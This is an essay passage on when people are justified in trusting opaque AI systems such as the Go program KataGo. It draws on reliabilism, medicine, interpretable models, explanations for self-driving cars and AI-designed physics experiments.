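Morse couldn't explain KataGo's second stone in its first game against Shin, but a player might still believe it was a good move simply because KataGo chose it. People often form beliefs this way, as when they read a thermometer without knowing how it works. Philosophers disagree about when such beliefs are justified, which matters for Go because nobody can check KataGo's moves by following its calculations.

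### Believing a result without following it

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation they can't follow. It builds on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

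In its usual form, the theory doesn't require the believer to have any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement because scientists do ask for such evidence, and they call the result computational reliabilism. Applied to Go, the argument is:

1. KataGo recommends this move.
2. In positions like this one, most moves that KataGo recommends are good.
3. The player has good evidence for this.
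4. So she is justified in believing that the move is good, even if she can't follow the calculation.

The argument allows for the occasional bad move, and it doesn't tell her why the move is good.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence, one of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world. KataGo's developers can verify that the code captures stones and counts points correctly. They can't verify the network's judgement this way, because nobody wrote down what the network should compute. But they can validate it by playing games or, in a few positions, by comparing its moves with an exact solver's.

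Another source is robustness analysis, which compares models that people have built in different ways. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other travel between regional populations. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the peak, so that result probably didn't come from a quirk of either model. The other two sources are a method's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

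Each source of evidence must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends. In Go the chain is unusually short because it ends when two people count the finished board.

Durán and Formanek also answer Julian Newman, who regards opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering. Newman argues that a well-built program consists of separate parts, so people can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also deliberately hides detail. KataGo supports their position for a different reason. Its moves would be hard to explain even if its code were perfectly organised, because the difficulty is in the weights.

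### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Few people would call these doctors unreasonable. A doctor can justify a prescription with evidence that patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't.

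Doctors have also trusted plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients because their theory predicted that the cancer would then return less often, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't. A Go teacher's reason for a joseki can also be wrong, and playing thousands of games tests it better than asking whether it sounds right.

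The comparison with medicines supports limited reliance. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and doctors keep watching for side effects. Similar limits for KataGo would specify the network, the number of visits and the kind of position. The network matters because KataGo's developers replace it regularly, while a drug's molecule stays the same. People therefore start out trusting a new network because of games that its predecessor played.

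### Which positions are alike?

The argument for trusting KataGo depends on the phrase "positions like this one". Suppose KataGo wins 99 per cent of ordinary games and 5 per cent of games in which its opponent builds a ring of the kind it misjudges. If q is the share of games with such a ring, then

win rate = (1 − q) × 0.99 + q × 0.05

A ring in one game out of 10,000 hardly affects the win rate, but if an opponent creates a ring in 90 per cent of games (q = 0.9), KataGo wins only 14.4 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the same network can be very reliable or very unreliable depending on who chooses the positions.

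If a program wins 1,000 test games in a row, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would lose fewer than three games in 1,000 against opponents who play like those in the test. Playing more games against similar opponents would not show how often it loses to opponents who play differently.

It is also hard to say what "like" means. Closing a gap in a ring can greatly change KataGo's evaluation even when a human player would see no important difference between the two boards. We would need to know something about how the network works to tell which positions are alike for it, and computational reliabilism was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

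The other sources of evidence would not have revealed the fault either. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings, so comparing the three programs could easily have made people more confident in the mistake. Robustness analysis works best when the models differ in ways that matter, and before the attack nobody knew which differences mattered. Human experts could have recognised the danger to a ring if shown the position, but nobody knew which positions to show them.

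A defender of reliabilism can reply that a justified belief can still be false. On this view, a player who trusted KataGo about a ring before the attack was justified but wrong. Now that people know about the fault, she should read the fight herself. This is a fair reply for someone who studies at home. It is less comforting for players whose opponents choose the positions, because reliabilism does not help them predict the next fault.

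### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision could seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can understand from the start. One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a much simpler model, which was about equally accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

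- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check these rules, notice what they leave out and argue that they are unfair. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

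COMPAS is an awkward example for a discussion of neural networks, because its opacity comes from secrecy. As Rudin acknowledges, people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison is a good reason for courts not to buy a secret model, but it doesn't show that simple rules can replace a large network.

Rudin also reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data are meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different methods on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of method, because the team could then correct the data and drop false assumptions.

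Rudin rejects the popular compromise of keeping an opaque model and building a second one to explain it. If the second model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which ones. Even when the answers match, the second model might compute them in an entirely different way, just as a commentator can explain a KataGo move with a good reason that played no part in the program's choice.

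Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would not exclude KataGo even if it covered games, because the best programs that gave reasons people could read reached only about 6 kyu. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes low-stakes decisions from high-stakes ones, and notes that machine learning was developed largely for tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements. Studying Go is surely a low-stakes use as well.

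A readable program might not have revealed the problem with rings any sooner. GNU Go's developers could read its code, but they still discovered many of its mistakes by watching it play badly. Readability helped them more with repairs, such as the one at K2, and on this point the evidence from Go supports Rudin.

### What Go has that a hospital lacks

Several features of Go make it fairly safe to rely on an opaque program, and most of them are missing when a hospital uses one to predict how pneumonia patients will do:

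| | Go | Pneumonia patients |
|---|---|---|
| Do conditions stay the same? | Yes, the rules are fixed | No, equipment and treatments change |
| Is the result certain? | Yes, both players can count the points | Partly; how a patient does also depends on the care she receives |
| Can developers repeat a test? | Yes, millions of times from any position | No, they can't treat the same illness twice |
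| What does an error cost? | Usually a game | Possibly a life |

Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. The word described the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. Such a network can become much less accurate when a hospital changes its machines, whereas a Go board never changes in this way.

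Good results can mislead when a program is put to a use nobody tested, as with the asthma patients whom one system recommended sending home. Those patients did well because they received intensive care, so a model that gives them a low risk is correct about what happens under the usual care. It becomes dangerous if the hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

KataGo's winning record is evidence that it chooses good moves for a player who will continue like KataGo. It is little evidence of how well KataGo teaches, though Go players can mistake it for that. A club player needs a move that she can follow up herself. If KataGo's first choice works only when followed by five precise moves, and its second choice is half a point worse but simple, the second is probably better for her.

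In a 2025 review of the debate about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who also examines the patient may catch the system's error. Similarly, a player reviewing her own game can look for a refutation of the move KataGo suggests, though this protects her only against errors she can recognise.

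### Whether explanations help people notice errors

An explanation can help people notice that a system is wrong, or it can make them trust the system more whether it is right or wrong. We can distinguish these effects by counting how often people accept correct and incorrect answers. Suppose they accept 80 per cent of each without explanations. If they accept 95 per cent of each with explanations, the explanations have only raised their trust. If they accept 85 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones, the explanations have helped them notice errors.

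Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published a study in September 2026 of CW-Net, a system that sits in the middle of the network that plans the car's path. They trained it on 130 million labelled scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist", according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the path, and the driver sees them on a screen. Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards is therefore much weaker here. Tomov, who works for Motional and helped lead the study, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading systems.

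On a private track, the test car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The screen showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

In another test the car stopped for a cyclist, but its "close to cyclist" reading was low. The sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't set up to use that information. A backup braking system was preventing a collision. The driver became more cautious after noticing the low reading, before anyone knew the full cause. Here an explanation justifiably reduced the driver's trust in a system that had appeared to work.

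These are single cases, but the team also ran larger studies online. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. In the second study, people who saw CW-Net's concepts predicted the car's behaviour better than those who saw information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

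This is good evidence that the explanations did more than reassure people, since trust alone doesn't help anyone predict an unexpected stop. But predicting what a car will do is easier than recognising that it is making a mistake and taking over in time. The researchers tested only one type of planner in a limited set of situations, and found that drivers needed time to interpret the numbers on the screen. CW-Net sometimes misidentifies concepts, and the network that produces them is still opaque.

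KataGo's ownership map is the closest thing most Go players have to such a screen. In a game with a doomed ring, the map would presumably show the ring as safe, which would accurately reflect KataGo's false evaluation. It would help only a player who could read the fight well enough to disagree. Researchers could test this by giving players some positions that KataGo judges correctly and some that it misjudges, showing the map to half the players, and counting how often each group accepts KataGo's move.

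### Physics that no physicist understands

Reliability is enough for someone who only wants a good move or a safe journey. But Hall and Vold argue in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* that people should learn how AI beat them at Go instead of only using its results. Go players can choose whether to make that effort, while physicists have less choice because explaining the world is a large part of their job.

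The physicist Mario Krenn has dealt with this problem since studying in Vienna, where his research group couldn't find an arrangement of laboratory equipment that would produce a particular quantum effect. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he described the available components mathematically, left a program running overnight and found a proposed solution the next day. Krenn and Champion (2026) report that such programs have since designed experiments that no human could find, and that laboratories have carried out many of them.

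A reliabilist would have little objection here, because physicists can build the experiment and see whether it works. But *Media Monitor* reports that Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, which Krenn calls unacceptable and a "dystopia of future science". *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a 2026 perspective article, similarly criticizes current research because opaque methods often displace simpler solutions and deeper understanding.

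Krenn proposes developing tools, possibly using AI themselves, that break such solutions into pieces people can manage. Krenn's own programs are somewhat encouraging. According to Scientific American, the team needed days or even weeks to understand the output of an early program called MELVIN, but they can understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately, and THESEUS is orders of magnitude faster. This is close to what Rudin recommends, since the team designed a program with readable results without giving up speed.

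People may not always be able to learn from a machine's solution. Krenn and Champion argue that when a machine answers a question humans couldn't, its solution must contain new ideas that people can learn from. The chess tables that win in 500 inexplicable moves give us reason to doubt this. Someone could divide such a win into 50 pieces of ten moves and still find no idea in any of them. Some solutions in physics might be like this too.

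People most need to understand a program when nobody can test its answers. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected research problems that would each take a leading expert about a day and whose solutions had never been published. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. Steed (2026), in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, gives the final score as 49 out of 50 and adds that the model found mistakes in several of the human solutions.

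That is an excellent record on problems with known answers. Steed also reports that researchers have used the same model to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, which no experiment or computer can currently check. Believing the result because of the model's score on Raju's problems would be like trusting KataGo to judge a ring because it wins ordinary games. Until someone finds a test, physicists will have to follow the argument themselves.
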